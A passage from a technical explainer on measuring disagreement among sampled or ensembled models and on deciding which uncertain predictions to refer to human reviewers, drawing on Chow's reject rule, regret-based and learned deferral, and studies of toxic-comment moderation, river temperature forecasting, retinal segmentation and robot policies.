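and the term between groups approaches zero as M grows. Kirsch demonstrated this with 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. As the groups got larger, their disagreement about house numbers collapsed, and they gradually became worse at detecting them.

Kirsch suggests that one wide network may act like an ensemble, because its layers average the outputs of many units. An ensemble of wide networks would then resemble an ensemble of ensembles. He supports this idea by splitting large networks into varied smaller ones, which recovered some of the missing disagreement, but he notes that other explanations remain possible.

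Shrinking disagreement doesn't always make the ranking of inputs worse. When Kirsch widened networks trained on handwritten digits, their mutual information, a measure of disagreement, fell, but they became slightly better at detecting pictures of clothing. But a threshold chosen for a small network might flag almost nothing after an upgrade to a larger one.

*Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation* (Christensen, Dahl and colleagues, 2026) also found low disagreement in medical images, using networks that outlined lung nodules, tumours behind the nose, and parts of the eye. The study tested 19 workable combinations of four ways to represent ambiguity in an outline and five ways to handle uncertainty about the model. In every combination that sampled the model's parameters, disagreement, measured by mutual information, averaged less than a fifth of the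 average entropy, even on images that differed from the training set.

The imbalance was worse for Monte Carlo dropout than for ensembles, and also worse for a method that fits independent bell curves to snapshots of the weights from late in one training run. Ensembles of five ordinary networks performed best overall. On three tasks (detecting unfamiliar images, predicting where experts disagree, and giving reliable probabilities), their average rank among the 19 combinations was 1.6 for the tumours, 2.5 for the eyes and 4.8 for the lungs. Christensen and colleagues think training networks from independent starts produces more varied weights than sampling from one training run can.

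Multiplying the mutual information by a constant before adding it to the average entropy did not help. Low mutual information relative to average entropy isn't an error in itself, since plentiful data should make models agree. Here, though, the models' disagreement contributed so little that total uncertainty was almost the same as average entropy.

### How precisely a few samples measure the spread

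A small number of samples also makes the spread imprecise. If the sampled probabilities roughly follow a bell curve, the relative error of their standard deviation is

relative error ≈ 1 / √(2(S − 1))

where S is the number of sampled models. The formula follows from the variance of a sample variance, which has a relative error of √(2/(S − 1)); taking the square root halves it. The error is 35% for 5 samples, 24% for 10, 16% for 20 and 7% for 100. With ten samples, an input whose true spread is 0.10 will usually have a measured spread between about 0.05 and 0.15. There is a small bias as well. Dividing by S instead of S − 1, as the definition of the predictive spread does, makes the result 11% smaller with five models.

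The bell curve fits poorly when a few models strongly disagree with the rest. A tenth of the plausible thresholds classify the digit with a top bar of 0.42 as a 7, and the rest classify it as a 1, so the true spread is 0.3. If the system draws only five thresholds, there is a 59% chance that all five classify the digit as a 1 and the measured spread is zero. With 20 thresholds, the chance is still 12%.

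Ranking inputs by their spread takes fewer samples than measuring each spread exactly. Tangsali and colleagues calculated the dropout spread at many points in one airflow, using 5, 10 and 20 passes, and compared the results with those from 40 passes. The rank correlations were 0.86, 0.94 and 0.98, respectively. Extra passes reduce only the random error from sampling. Fellaji and Pennerath got the same results with 10 dropout passes as with 30, so the hole they found was not due to too few samples.

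### Remedies and what they leave unsolved

Training models independently is the simplest way to get more varied samples. Smith and Gal combined several dropout networks, each trained from its own random start, and this removed some of the regions far from the training data where a single network's samples had wrongly agreed. Random starts may not reach every group of plausible models, or reach each group in proportion to its posterior probability. Independent training also does not correct for label errors, because every network learns from the same labels.

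*JUCAL* corrects the balance between disagreement and average entropy after training. The usual correction, temperature scaling, adjusts the averaged prediction with one number, so it can't make the system less confident about unfamiliar inputs and more confident about familiar ones at the same time. JUCAL uses two numbers. If z is one model's logit for an input and z̄ is the average logit over the models, the adjusted logit is

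z′ = [ z̄ + c₂(z − z̄) ] / c₁

A c₁ above 1 makes every model less confident, and a c₂ above 1 moves the models further apart. The method tries many pairs of values and keeps the pair that gives the highest probability to the correct labels in a held-out data set. The table shows the effect on three inputs when c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 3.

| Logits before | Mean and spread before | Logits after | Mean and spread after |
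|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 | 0.88 and 0.01 | 1.7, 2.0, 2.3 | 0.88 and 0.03 |
| 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 | 0.85 and 0.09 | −1.0, 2.0, 5.0 | 0.71 and 0.32 |
| 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 | 0.88 and 0 | 2.0, 2.0, 2.0 | 0.88 and 0 |

The adjustment can amplify weak disagreement, but its effect is large only where the models already disagree noticeably. It has no effect where they agree completely, so it can't reveal a mistake that all the models share.

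In text classification tests, JUCAL's average penalty for assigning a low probability to the correct label was up to 15% lower than that of other calibration methods. On most data sets, it also reduced the average error rate on the cases that remained after rejecting the most uncertain ones. Five models with JUCAL often did better than fifty with temperature scaling. However, the tests used fairly large held-out sets, and the constants that work best on familiar data may not suit new conditions. When Tangsali and colleagues scaled dropout's spread to fit familiar wing angles, the method's errors at more extreme angles were still about twice as large as the scaled spread implied.

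A separate detector can look for unfamiliar inputs directly. The Mahalanobis distance worked well for house numbers, and Leibig and colleagues' autoencoder worked well for photographs that did not show eyes. But a detector that measures distance in a network's internal features depends on the network separating unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. Tangsali and colleagues tested a Gaussian process, a model whose uncertainty depends on distance from learned reference points. It scored 0.91 at detecting unfamiliar wing angles, compared with 0.77 for dropout, but only 0.45 at detecting notchbacks. A detector of unfamiliar inputs also won't catch a familiar kind of image that is mislabeled in the training set.

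### Checks before relying on the spread

A team can test for most of these problems before it uses the spread to decide what people review:

1. Draw a fresh set of samples and calculate the spread again for the same inputs. If many inputs move above or below the threshold, use more samples. With an ensemble, compare two halves of its members, or train a second ensemble.

2. With Markov chain sampling, run several chains from different starts and compare their predictions. A standard diagnostic, R-hat, compares the variance of all the chains' samples together with the variance within each chain, and should be close to 1. Izmailov and colleagues found values below 1.1 for about 91% of the predicted probabilities in their image task, although some individual weights had far higher values. Since the spread depends on predictions, R-hat should be calculated for those as well as for the weights.

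3. Train the models on a tenth of the data and then on all of it, and compare the average spread on the same test inputs. It should fall. In JUCAL's text experiments, the estimated epistemic uncertainty fell on all six data sets with 50 models, and on five of the six with 5 models. A rise suggests something like the uncertainty hole.

4. Collect inputs that are unfamiliar to different degrees, such as images from a new scanner, a class missing from the training set and outright nonsense. Compare their spreads with those of ordinary inputs, and check whether the spread grows as fast as the error rate.

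5. Ask people to label a random sample of low-spread inputs without showing them the model's answer or the original label. This is the only check on the list that can expose errors in the training labels. If they find no mistakes in 300 inputs, the error rate among low-spread inputs is probably below 1%, at 95% confidence. The sample should include enough cases of any rare but dangerous class, because 300 skin images chosen at random might contain very few melanomas.

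The results apply only to the system the team tested. A larger network, a different dropout rate or a new step size can change how much the sampled models disagree, even if accuracy stays the same, so the team should repeat the checks after any such change.

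## Where to set the threshold and what the spread adds

A team that trusts its predictive spread still has to decide how much uncertainty justifies human review. The standard answer is Chow's rule, which does not use the spread. It is named after C. K. Chow, whose paper *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970) described the best way to trade errors against rejected inputs.

### Chow's rule

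Suppose a wrong decision costs L, a review costs c, and the reviewer never makes a mistake. If the system decides, it picks the class with the highest predictive mean, m, at an expected cost of L(1 − m). It should therefore refer the input when

L(1 − m) > c

With L = 10 and c = 1, the system refers every input whose highest mean is below 0.9. Real reviewers make mistakes too. If they are wrong with probability e, a referral costs c + Le on average, and the rule becomes

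L(1 − m) > c + Le

A reviewer error rate of e = 0.05 raises the expected-cost threshold for review from 1 to 1.5, so the system refers only inputs with a mean below 0.85. It would refer a digit with a mean of 0.87 to a perfect reviewer, but not to one who errs 5% of the time. At e = 0.4 the threshold reaches 5, the highest expected cost an automatic choice between two classes can have, so review never lowers the expected cost.

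### The case against the spread

Chow's rule uses the predictive mean but no measure of disagreement. Each sampled model gives an expected loss of L(1 − p), where p is its probability for the chosen class. Averaging these losses gives L(1 − m), where m is the mean of p, however much the models disagree. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (Franc and Paplham, 2025) gives the general version, in which the best rule compares the loss from rejecting an input with the expected loss under the averaged prediction. The lecture notes *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) give the same result for any risk-neutral decision-maker.

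For a single decision under a trusted posterior, the spread seems to add nothing beyond the mean. The sampled models still matter because they produce that mean. In an earlier example, averaging lowered a probability from 0.90 to 0.87, which would turn an automatic decision into a referral if the cutoff were 0.88.

The weak point in the objection is e, because Chow's rule, as written above, treats the reviewer as equally reliable on every input. Suppose every model gives a smudged digit a 0.7 probability of being a 7, while for a barred digit, 70% of the models put all their probability on 7 and the other 30% put all of it on 1. Suppose also that the reviewer knows the true probabilities for each digit but nothing more.

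| | Smudged digit | Barred digit |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive mean for "7" | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Predictive spread | 0 | 0.46 |
| Error rate if the system decides | 30% | 30% |
| Error rate if the reviewer decides | 30% | 0% |
| Expected cost if the system decides | 3 | 3 |
| Expected cost if the reviewer decides | 4 | 1 |

The reviewer also answers "7" on the smudged digit and is wrong 30% of the time, so review adds a cost of 1 without reducing the error rate. On the barred digit, the reviewer corrects every error. Chow's rule would refer both digits if it assumed a perfect reviewer.

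Franc and Paplham call the avoidable part of the error the regret. It is the expected loss of the system's decision minus the expected loss of someone who knows the true model. Their alternative rule refers an input when the regret exceeds the cost of rejecting it. If all errors are equally bad, then

regret = average of the models' highest probabilities − m

This gives 0 for the smudged digit and 0.3 for the barred one. Images A and B from the first section, which both had a mean of 0.50, have regrets of about 0.01 and 0.34.

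Regret can be zero even when the spread is not. If half the models give a digit a 0.6 probability of being a 7 and half give it 0.8, the spread is 0.10, but the regret is zero because every model recommends the same answer. Under some other loss functions, regret is itself a measure of spread. It equals the variance between the models under squared error, and the mutual information between the label and the model under logarithmic loss.

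### Reviewers who know more than the models

Most reviewers fall somewhere between Chow's perfect one and one who knows only the true probabilities. Suppose a reviewer corrects all the avoidable errors and a share q of the others. Write E for the regret and A for the error that would remain even if the true model were known, so that A + E = 1 − m. A review then saves

L(E + qA)

This is Chow's rule for a perfect reviewer when q = 1 and the regret rule when q = 0. At q = 0.2, reviewing the smudged digit saves 0.6, which is less than the review costs, but reviewing the barred digit still saves 3.

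Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, reach the same family of rules from a different question, which is how a system can decide as many inputs as possible while keeping both its error and its regret below set limits. The best score is always a weighted sum, (1 − λ)A + λE, where A is the models' own uncertainty, E is their disagreement, and λ is between ½ and 1. If a reviewer corrects a share q of the unavoidable errors, then λ = 1/(1 + q). Disagreement should therefore get at least as much weight as the models' own uncertainty, and more whenever the reviewer can't correct all of those errors.

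The theorem uses the true values of A and E, which a working system can only estimate. The spread predicts the reviewer's advantage only if the reviewer struggles with the same inputs as the best possible model. A clerk who can read the name of the town may identify the smudged digit as easily as the barred one, and in that case Chow's original rule is the better guide. A team can check whether this applies to its reviewers by measuring their accuracy at different levels of spread, or by learning a deferral rule from their past decisions.

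### When the mean is not enough

Chow's rule also assumes that the predictive mean is right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. The spread gives some idea of how fragile the mean is. Suppose 80% of the sampled models are certain that a digit is a 7 and 20% give that answer a probability of 0.6. The mean is 0.92, so a system with a cutoff of 0.9 would decide the digit itself. If the sampler visited the doubtful models too rarely, and they deserve half the weight, the mean should be 0.80 and a person should see the digit. When every model returns 0.92, no reweighting of them can change the result. (A sampler that missed the doubtful models entirely would give no such warning.)

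Risk aversion is another reason to look at the spread, but only when there is more than one decision. A single answer is either right or wrong, so even a cautious manager can judge its risk from the mean. Suppose the post office receives 1,000 copies of the smudged digit and 1,000 of the barred one, and everyone who writes the barred shape means the same digit by it. The expected number of errors is 300 in each batch. For the smudged digits, the actual number will fall between 270 and 330 about 95% of the time. For the barred digits, there is a 70% chance of no errors and a 30% chance of 1,000. A manager who would rather accept about 300 errors than a 30% chance of 1,000 would have the barred digits reviewed first.

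Reviewing one barred digit would also show which models are right about the other 999, whereas a label for the smudged digit would rule out none of the models. The spread is therefore relevant when reviewers' answers go back into training, but it is only a rough guide to which inputs to label. According to Paplhám and colleagues, the best input to label is the one that would most reduce the retrained model's error across all inputs, and a strange image with a high spread may be too rare to matter. In their tests of fourteen methods on data with repeated human labels, the methods that were best at identifying regret were mostly not the best at choosing training examples. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* concludes more generally that the decision and its losses determine which measure to use.

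### Cutoffs, budgets and overlapping intervals

Many systems use simpler rules. The simplest is a fixed cutoff, such as referring every input with a spread above 0.2. It needs no estimate of costs, but a cutoff that suits one set of models may be useless for another. In *Combining model and parameter uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Hubin and Storvik (2019) had several networks classify a handwritten digit only if the highest predictive mean exceeded 0.95. A network based on a form of dropout classified about 9,580 of the 10,000 test images, while a network with a different prior classified between 2 and 7. When both had to classify every image, their accuracies were 98.4% and 98.2%. The cutoff applied to the mean, not the spread, but sampling methods differ just as much in how far their models disagree.

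A review budget removes the need to choose a threshold in advance. The system ranks the inputs and sends the highest-ranked to reviewers until their time runs out, so the workload stays steady whether the day's inputs are easy or hard. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, prove that ranking by expected saving gives the lowest expected cost. The expected saving is the expected cost of an automatic decision minus that of a review. The system should stop early if this saving falls to zero. Each additional review saves no more than the one before it, so doubling the number of reviewers less than doubles the total saving unless every review saves the same amount.

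In *Variational Inference to Measure Model Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks*, Posch, Steinbrener and Pilz (2019) ran each digit through a Bayesian network 100 times and, for every class, found the 95% credible interval, the range containing the middle 95% of the sampled probabilities. They counted a prediction as uncertain if the predicted class's interval overlapped with any other class's interval. An application could then repeat the classification or pass the image to a person. In *Correlated Parameters to Accurately Measure Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks*, Posch and Pilz (2019) applied the same test to CIFAR-10 photographs, using a network whose sampled parameters could vary together. Each test set had 10,000 images.

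| Images | Interval | Images flagged | Errors among them | Error rate on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 95% | 377 | 80 of 94 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95% | 3,703 | 1,629 of 2,032 | 6.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 99% | 4,469 | 1,782 of 2,032 | 4.5% |

The width of the interval acts as the threshold. Widening it from 95% to 99% flagged 766 more photographs, 153 of which the network had misclassified. The network also confidently misclassified 14 digits, more than half of which looked at least as much like the predicted digit as the labelled one.

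With two classes, the intervals overlap exactly when the interval for either class contains 0.5. The 95% version therefore refers an input to a reviewer if more than about 2.5% of the models favour the other answer. Like the regret rule, it would flag the barred digit and leave the smudged one to the system. It would also accept a digit on which every model returns 0.51, which is sensible only if a reviewer would do no better than the system. The ends of the intervals depend on very few samples. Posch and Pilz used 200 passes, so only one sample lies beyond each end of a 99% interval.

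### Combining the mean and the spread

A rule can also use closeness to the class boundary and disagreement together. Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, tested one on networks that trace blood vessels in retinal photographs by classifying each pixel as vessel or background. If u is a pixel's uncertainty and m is its predictive mean for "vessel", then

score = u × (1 − 2|m − 0.5|)

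Two pixels with u = 0.05 and means of 0.52 and 0.92 have combined scores of 0.048 and 0.008. A cutoff on u alone would flag both or neither, whereas the combined score ranks the borderline pixel well above the other.

Maganti measured u in two ways. The first was the mutual information from 30 passes of Monte Carlo dropout. The second was test-time augmentation, which ran a single network on six flipped or rotated versions of the photograph and took the variance of its predictions. Augmentation uses no sampled models, so it measures sensitivity to the image's orientation rather than uncertainty about the parameters. Maganti paired each measure with three policies: a fixed cutoff, a cutoff chosen for each photograph to defer a set share of its pixels, and the combined score.

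| Source of uncertainty | Policy | Pixels deferred | Fall in error rate on the rest | Share of all errors deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Fixed cutoff | 33.4% | 26.5% | 51% |
| Dropout | Cutoff per photograph | 25.0% | 42.4% | 57% |
| Dropout | Combined score | 10.9% | 48.8% | 54% |
| Augmentation | Fixed cutoff | 13.2% | 55.1% | 61% |
| Augmentation | Cutoff per photograph | 25.0% | 79.5% | 85% |
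| Augmentation | Combined score | 12.1% | 55.1% | 60% |

The last column follows from the error rates before and after deferral. Its values are higher than the fall in the error rate because the remaining errors are spread over fewer pixels after deferral.

With dropout, the combined score caught slightly more errors than the fixed cutoff while deferring a third as many pixels. In a separate comparison, with both scores allowed to defer 10% of pixels, the combined score lowered the error rate by 38.6%, compared with 14.7% for mutual information alone. The largest improvement in the table, 79.5%, came from augmentation, so it is not evidence for sampling models. Dropout achieved 42.4% under the same policy.

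These results show that the mean adds a great deal to the spread. They don't show how much the spread adds to the mean, because none of the six combinations used the mean alone. The main test set also had only 20 photographs, and no clinician reviewed the deferred pixels.

### Putting a price on errors and reviews

Yu and colleagues come closer to testing whether disagreement is worth using once errors and reviews have a price. Their task was to predict on which days the Columbia River would be warmer than 18°C, which can harm migrating salmon. Three kinds of tree-based model, combined in an ensemble, made the prediction from the weather and the river's flow. A review cost 1 unit, a false alarm 3 and a missed warm day 100. (The prices were illustrative.)

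Unequal costs require different thresholds for the two answers. With a perfect reviewer, the system should refer a day it predicts to be cool if the chance of error exceeds 1/100, and a day it predicts to be warm if that chance exceeds 1/3. If the reviewer is right with probability a, and p is the probability of a warm day, the expected cost of a referral is

1 + (1 − a)[100p + 3(1 − p)]

For a reviewer who is right 95% of the time, this raises the threshold on predicted-cool days from 1% to about 1.2%.

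The study compared Chow's rule, applied to the ensemble's probabilities, with a second model trained to estimate the chance of error. That model used six groups of signals, including the standard deviation across the ensemble. The results cover 1,208 days from 2015 onwards and assume a perfect reviewer.

| Policy | Days reviewed | Cost per day |
|---|---|---|
| No review, with the warm/cool cutoff adjusted for costs | 0% | 0.596 |
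| Learned estimate of error | 44.0% | 0.567 |
| Chow's rule | 31.0% | 0.416 |

The learned estimate ranked errors slightly better than the ensemble's confidence did, scoring 0.889 against 0.869, where 0.5 is guessing. It still led to a higher cost, because the decision depended on recognising risks of around 1% and the estimate was trained on data containing only about 100 errors. Removing any one group of signals, including the ensemble's standard deviation, never raised the cost. The spread therefore had no measurable benefit here, though the other signals may have carried the same information. The task was also easy, since the month alone predicted warm days with 94.1% accuracy, better than the ensemble's 92.7%.

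The learned estimate had a lower cost than Chow's rule on six of twelve other classifiers. A simpler correction, which recalibrated each classifier's confidence separately for its two answers, also beat Chow's rule on six, and its average cost was about the same as that of the full set of signals. Most of the learned estimate's benefit therefore seems to come from correcting the probabilities.

Imperfect reviewers changed the results much more. The ensemble was already right on 93% of the days that the learned policy referred, because even a small chance of missing a warm day justified a review. Simulated reviewers who were right 90% of the time lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 91.3%, while those who were right 95% of the time raised it to 93.6%. When reviewers were right 70% of the time, the cost rose to 1.994 per day if the rule assumed they were perfect and to 1.563 if it used their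 actual accuracy. Both costs are far higher than that of adjusting the automatic cutoff and reviewing nothing.

The best ranking also depended on limited review capacity. When the share of days to review was fixed, Chow's ranking had the lowest cost at 15–20%, while other rankings did better at lower and higher shares.

Yu and colleagues then applied the system, unchanged, to ten other river stations, where its error rate ranged from 33.6% to 82.8%. Chow's rule referred only 8.2–35.6% of the days there, about the same share as before or less. A detector based on distance from the training data flagged every day at every station. Reviewing every day had the lowest cost at eight of the ten stations, assuming perfect reviewers with unlimited time. Without such reviewers, a system needs a default outcome. When reviewers could check only 10–50% of days, the learned estimate and Chow's rule performed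 almost identically, so knowing that a station was unfamiliar did not help much in choosing which days to check.

### Why a threshold drifts and how to re-estimate it

Chow's rule failed at the new stations even though the costs had not changed, because the ensemble's probabilities no longer matched its error rates. A cutoff on the spread is more fragile, since the spread is neither a cost nor a chance of error. A team chooses a cutoff of 0.2 because, in its old data, the ensemble was wrong often enough on inputs above that level to justify a review. New equipment, new kinds of input or retraining can break that link. Retraining on more examples shrinks the spread of an ambiguous digit without making the digit easier to read. The right cutoff also changes when the costs change. If a backlog doubles the cost of a review from 1 to 2, Chow's cutoff for a perfect reviewer falls from 0.9 to 0.8.

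Deferral may become less effective without any change in the number of referrals. In Maganti's tests on retinal photographs, deferring pixels reduced the error rate by 45.6%, but by only 7.9% after Maganti added mild noise and blur. The policy set a separate cutoff for each photograph, so it kept deferring the same share of pixels.

A team that only wants to keep the review workload steady can reset the cutoff from recent inputs without labels. To refer 10% of inputs, it sets the cutoff at the value that 10% of last month's spreads exceeded. Checking whether the cutoff is still appropriate requires labels, which reviewers normally produce only for referred inputs. The team can get labels for other inputs by repeating the earlier random check of low-spread inputs, this time sampling mostly from those just below the cutoff.

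Suppose the cutoff is 0.20, with L = 10 and c = 1. The team draws 200 automatic decisions with spreads between 0.15 and 0.20, has people review them, and later establishes the correct answers. The classifier was wrong on 30 and the reviewers on 4. Reviewing such inputs would reduce the expected loss by 10 × (0.15 − 0.02) = 1.30 each, which exceeds c, so the cutoff should drop to 0.15. If the classifier had been wrong on only 20, the reduction would be 0.80 and the cutoff should not drop. The same calculation for inputs just above 0.20 shows whether it should rise. The average error rate of all referred inputs isn't enough to set the cutoff, because a few very uncertain inputs can make the average high even when inputs near the cutoff aren't worth reviewing.

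Rare but serious errors need much larger samples. Estimating an error rate of about 1% to within half a percentage point takes roughly 1,500 labelled inputs. The team should also test the new cutoff on data collected after the data used to set it, since a random split would hide any drift between the two periods. For image segmentation, Maganti suggests regularly measuring how well uncertainty ranks errors on a small labelled set, and switching from deferring single pixels to flagging whole images if the score falls below about 0.70.

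## Sending flagged cases to a human reviewer

Referring an input improves the outcome only if the reviewer does better on it than the system would have done. Suppose a classifier has an overall accuracy of Acc and refers a share α of its inputs. On those inputs, the classifier would have been right with probability a, and the reviewer is right with probability h. Together, their accuracy is

combined accuracy = Acc + α(h − a)

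Uncertainty measures look for inputs with a low a. The benefit depends just as much on h, which many experiments simply set to 1.

### The perfect-reviewer assumption

In *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021) studied which online comments a moderator with limited time should read. They trained classifiers to recognise toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages, then tested them on other Wikipedia comments and on comments from about 50 English-language news sites. Each classifier sent between 0.1% and 20% of the comments to a simulated moderator, who they explicitly assumed would label every one correctly.

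With h = 1, the gain is α(1 − a), where 1 − a is the share of referred comments that the classifier would have got wrong. Kivlichan and colleagues call this share the review efficiency. For example, if a classifier is 92% accurate, refers 10% of comments and has a review efficiency of 40%, the combined accuracy is 96%.

One study compared two ways of choosing which comments moderators review. Many platforms send them the comments with the highest predicted probability of being toxic, p. The alternative ranks comments by uncertainty, p(1 − p), and sends those closest to the class boundary. This raised review efficiency by more than 30 percentage points. The efficiency advantage disappeared when moderators could read a large share of the comments, and it disappeared at a smaller share on the news sites, where only 2.5% of comments were toxic. Even then, the model and moderators together separated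 toxic from harmless comments better with the uncertainty ranking.

The results support reviewing uncertain comments, but they provide little evidence about the value of disagreement between models. The score p(1 − p) depends only on the predictive mean, so a single network can compute it. On the Wikipedia comments, a single network and an ensemble of ten ranked their errors almost equally well. Changing the review strategy helped more than changing the model.

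The simulated moderator also hides an important difference between scores. In the earlier example of 1,000 digits, the classifier misread half of the 100 smudged digits and half of the 100 barred 7s. A perfect reviewer would raise accuracy from 86% to 91% with either group, but a real clerk would do so only with the barred 7s. An evaluation with a perfect reviewer can even favour a score that picks only ambiguous inputs, because a classifier makes many errors on them and the simulated reviewer corrects them all.

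Reviewers are likely to disagree about toxic comments. Kivlichan and colleagues note that people may label the same comment differently because they interpret the comment or the guidelines differently. They call for tests with real moderators.

### A robot with a fallible supervisor

*Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision–Language–Action Policies* (Keller, Bloße and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest test of referral to an imperfect reviewer. The test used robot policies, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements, on ten simulated household tasks. If the robot's own policy was uncertain about a starting situation, a stronger policy, standing in for a human helper, could take over the task. The stronger policy had learned from more demonstrations and succeeded in 78–81% of its attempts. The robot's own policy succeeded in 24% at first and 47–53% after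 ten rounds of further training.

Both policies attempted each of 500 starting situations three times, which gave an estimate of how much a handover would gain or lose in each one. For any ranking of the situations, Keller and colleagues plotted the combined success rate against the share handed over, and measured the area under the curve:

gain score = (area for the ranking − area for random referral) / (area for hindsight − area for random referral)

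Random referral scores 0, and hindsight, which ranks situations by the supervisor's observed advantage, scores 1. A ranking that does worse than random scores below 0. A situation in which both policies have the same chance of success adds nothing, so finding cases that are hard for everyone does little to raise a ranking's score.

| Ranking | All tasks together | Within a task |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between two networks | 0.48 | 0.07 |
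| Kernel variance, from the scene and instruction | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Kernel variance, from the planned movement | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| Number of training demonstrations for the task | 0.52 | 0 |
| Supervisor's gain in one earlier attempt | – | 0.27 |

The first column averages results from before and after the further training, while the second uses only results from after it. Disagreement scored 0.31 across tasks after the further training, so the like-for-like drop is from 0.31 to 0.07.

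Disagreement mainly showed which tasks the training data covered. Before the further training, the robot's policy had been trained on demonstrations of only three of the ten tasks. It succeeded in 70–88% of its attempts at those and almost always failed at the other seven. Two networks trained on the same demonstrations tend to agree on the tasks demonstrated and differ on the rest, but counting the demonstrations worked at least as well and needed no second network. However, this count won't be available when a robot faces a new task or scene.

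The low scores within tasks are weaker evidence against disagreement than they look. After the further training, 44% of the variation in success was between repeats of the same situation, so luck determined much of the outcome. Ranking situations by the supervisor's gain in one attempt scored only 0.27 when tested on the other two attempts.

Three scores based on the entropy of a single network's outputs did worse across tasks, at 0.29, −0.06 and −0.13. In the hippocampus study, however, entropy caught more failures than disagreement did. One likely reason for the different results is that the robot's supervisor differed from the first policy mainly in having more training. Handing over to the supervisor therefore helped where the first policy lacked training, and disagreement is supposed to detect those cases.

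The kernel variance measures missing training more directly. It takes the list of numbers z that the network computes internally for a situation and compares it with the lists for the training demonstrations, Z. The comparison uses a kernel k, which is 1 for identical lists and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

u(z) = 1 − k(z, Z)(K + λI)⁻¹k(Z, z)

Here K contains the kernel values between pairs of demonstrations, and λ is a small constant. With a single demonstration and λ = 0.01, the variance is 0.01 at the demonstration itself, 0.64 one kernel width away and almost exactly 1 three kernel widths away. The formula doesn't use the policy's successes or failures. Scoring all 500 situations on a graphics processor took 0.8 or 8.9 minutes, depending on the version, compared with 38.8 minutes for two-network disagreement.

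Keller and colleagues then created differences within tasks, for example by blacking out a camera or rewording the instruction, and trained a new supervisor on the same kinds of changes. The within-task score rose to 0.40 for disagreement and 0.46 for the kernel variance based on planned movements. With the robot's wrist camera blacked out, the supervisor succeeded in 50% of attempts and the first policy in none. With strongly reworded instructions, the supervisor succeeded in 58% and the first policy in 13%. But moving the main camera hurt both policies about equally, and when an obstruction hid most of the target object, the supervisor did 9 percentage points worse than the first policy. In those situations, an alarm can correctly flag an unfamiliar input and still lead to a useless or harmful handover.

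The supervisor had practised these particular changes, and it always took over before the task began. A person might have different strengths and would need time to understand the situation.

### Learning to defer

If the reviewer's advantage is what counts, a system can try to predict it. This approach is called learning to defer, and Madras and colleagues introduced it in 2018. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026), in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, give the best rule for a classifier that is already trained. It refers an input x when

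expected loss of the classifier on x − expected loss of the reviewer on x ≥ c

where c is the cost of a review. This is Chow's rule with a reviewer error rate that can differ from one input to the next.

To learn such a rule, a team needs past cases with the classifier's answer, the reviewer's answer and the correct one. A simple method gives each case a value of +1 if only the reviewer was right, −1 if only the classifier was right, and 0 otherwise. A second model then learns to predict this value from the input, and it can also use the predictive spread. In the digit example, the value averages 0.5 for the barred 7s. It averages 0 for the smudged digits because the clerk is right about them as often as the classifier. If the team counts an error as ten times as bad as a review, the rule refers only the barred 7s.

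Soen and colleagues show that uncertainty about the label isn't enough to justify a referral. Their rule compares the inputs on which the classifier does well with those on which the expert does well. They prove that any input it refers would also pass Chow's test after a change to the label probabilities. The change multiplies each label's probability by exp(−loss/γ), then rescales the results to add up to 1. Here "loss" is the expert's loss if that label is correct, and γ controls the strength of the effect. This gives more weight to labels on which the expert does well. In their words, the rule defers when labels are ambiguous "in a way that favors the expert".

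Suppose a digit is equally likely to be a 1 or a 7, and the clerk would answer "7". If an error has a loss of 1 and γ = 1, the adjusted probability of a 7 is 0.73. If the classifier would also answer "7", both have an expected loss of 0.27, so referring the digit to the clerk gains nothing, even though it is as ambiguous as possible.

If a team learns a rule from past cases and treats the reviewer's answers as correct, the training data again makes the reviewer look perfect. The records must also include reviews of inputs that the current system would decide itself, because otherwise they contain no evidence of whether the reviewer does better on those inputs. A learned rule can also have too few errors to learn from, as happened in the river study, where Chow's rule led to lower costs than an estimate trained on about 100 errors.

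### Which cases should a person see?

In 2026, two groups proposed nearly opposite rules for choosing which inputs to send to a human reviewer. Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues (2026), in *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition*, send the inputs on which people disagree. Inoshita and Ueno's rule for facial expressions sends unfamiliar inputs and only reports how ambiguous the others are.

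A concept bottleneck model estimates a few concepts that people can understand, such as whether a restaurant review praises the food, and uses them to predict the final label. In Mukherjee and colleagues' version, five small predictors estimate the probability of each concept. The lowest and highest estimates form a range, called a credal set, and the variance between the five measures their disagreement. A separate output learns to predict how much annotators disagree. The scheme forms four groups by splitting both measures at their medians. For each group, the table shows the model's accuracy on restaurant reviews and what the two schemes would do.

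| Predicted ambiguity | Model disagreement | Accuracy | Mukherjee and colleagues | Inoshita and Ueno |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 78.8% | Decide automatically | Decide automatically |
| Low | High | 56.6% | Collect training data | Send to a person |
| High | Low | 85.7% | Send to a person | Report the ambiguity |
| High | High | 65.3% | Decline to decide | Send to a person |

Mukherjee and colleagues argue that ambiguous texts require judgement and should go to a person. One example is the one-word review "Disappointing." The model correctly classified it as negative, but people could reasonably differ over how negative it is or what it refers to. When the predictors disagree on a clear text, the remedy is instead to train the model on more examples of that kind.

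Inoshita and Ueno treat differences between annotators as a real property of a face. One more person's opinion would not settle which emotion the face shows, so reporting that people would disagree is more honest. But when an image is unfamiliar to the model, its probabilities may mean little, and a person might immediately see what is wrong.

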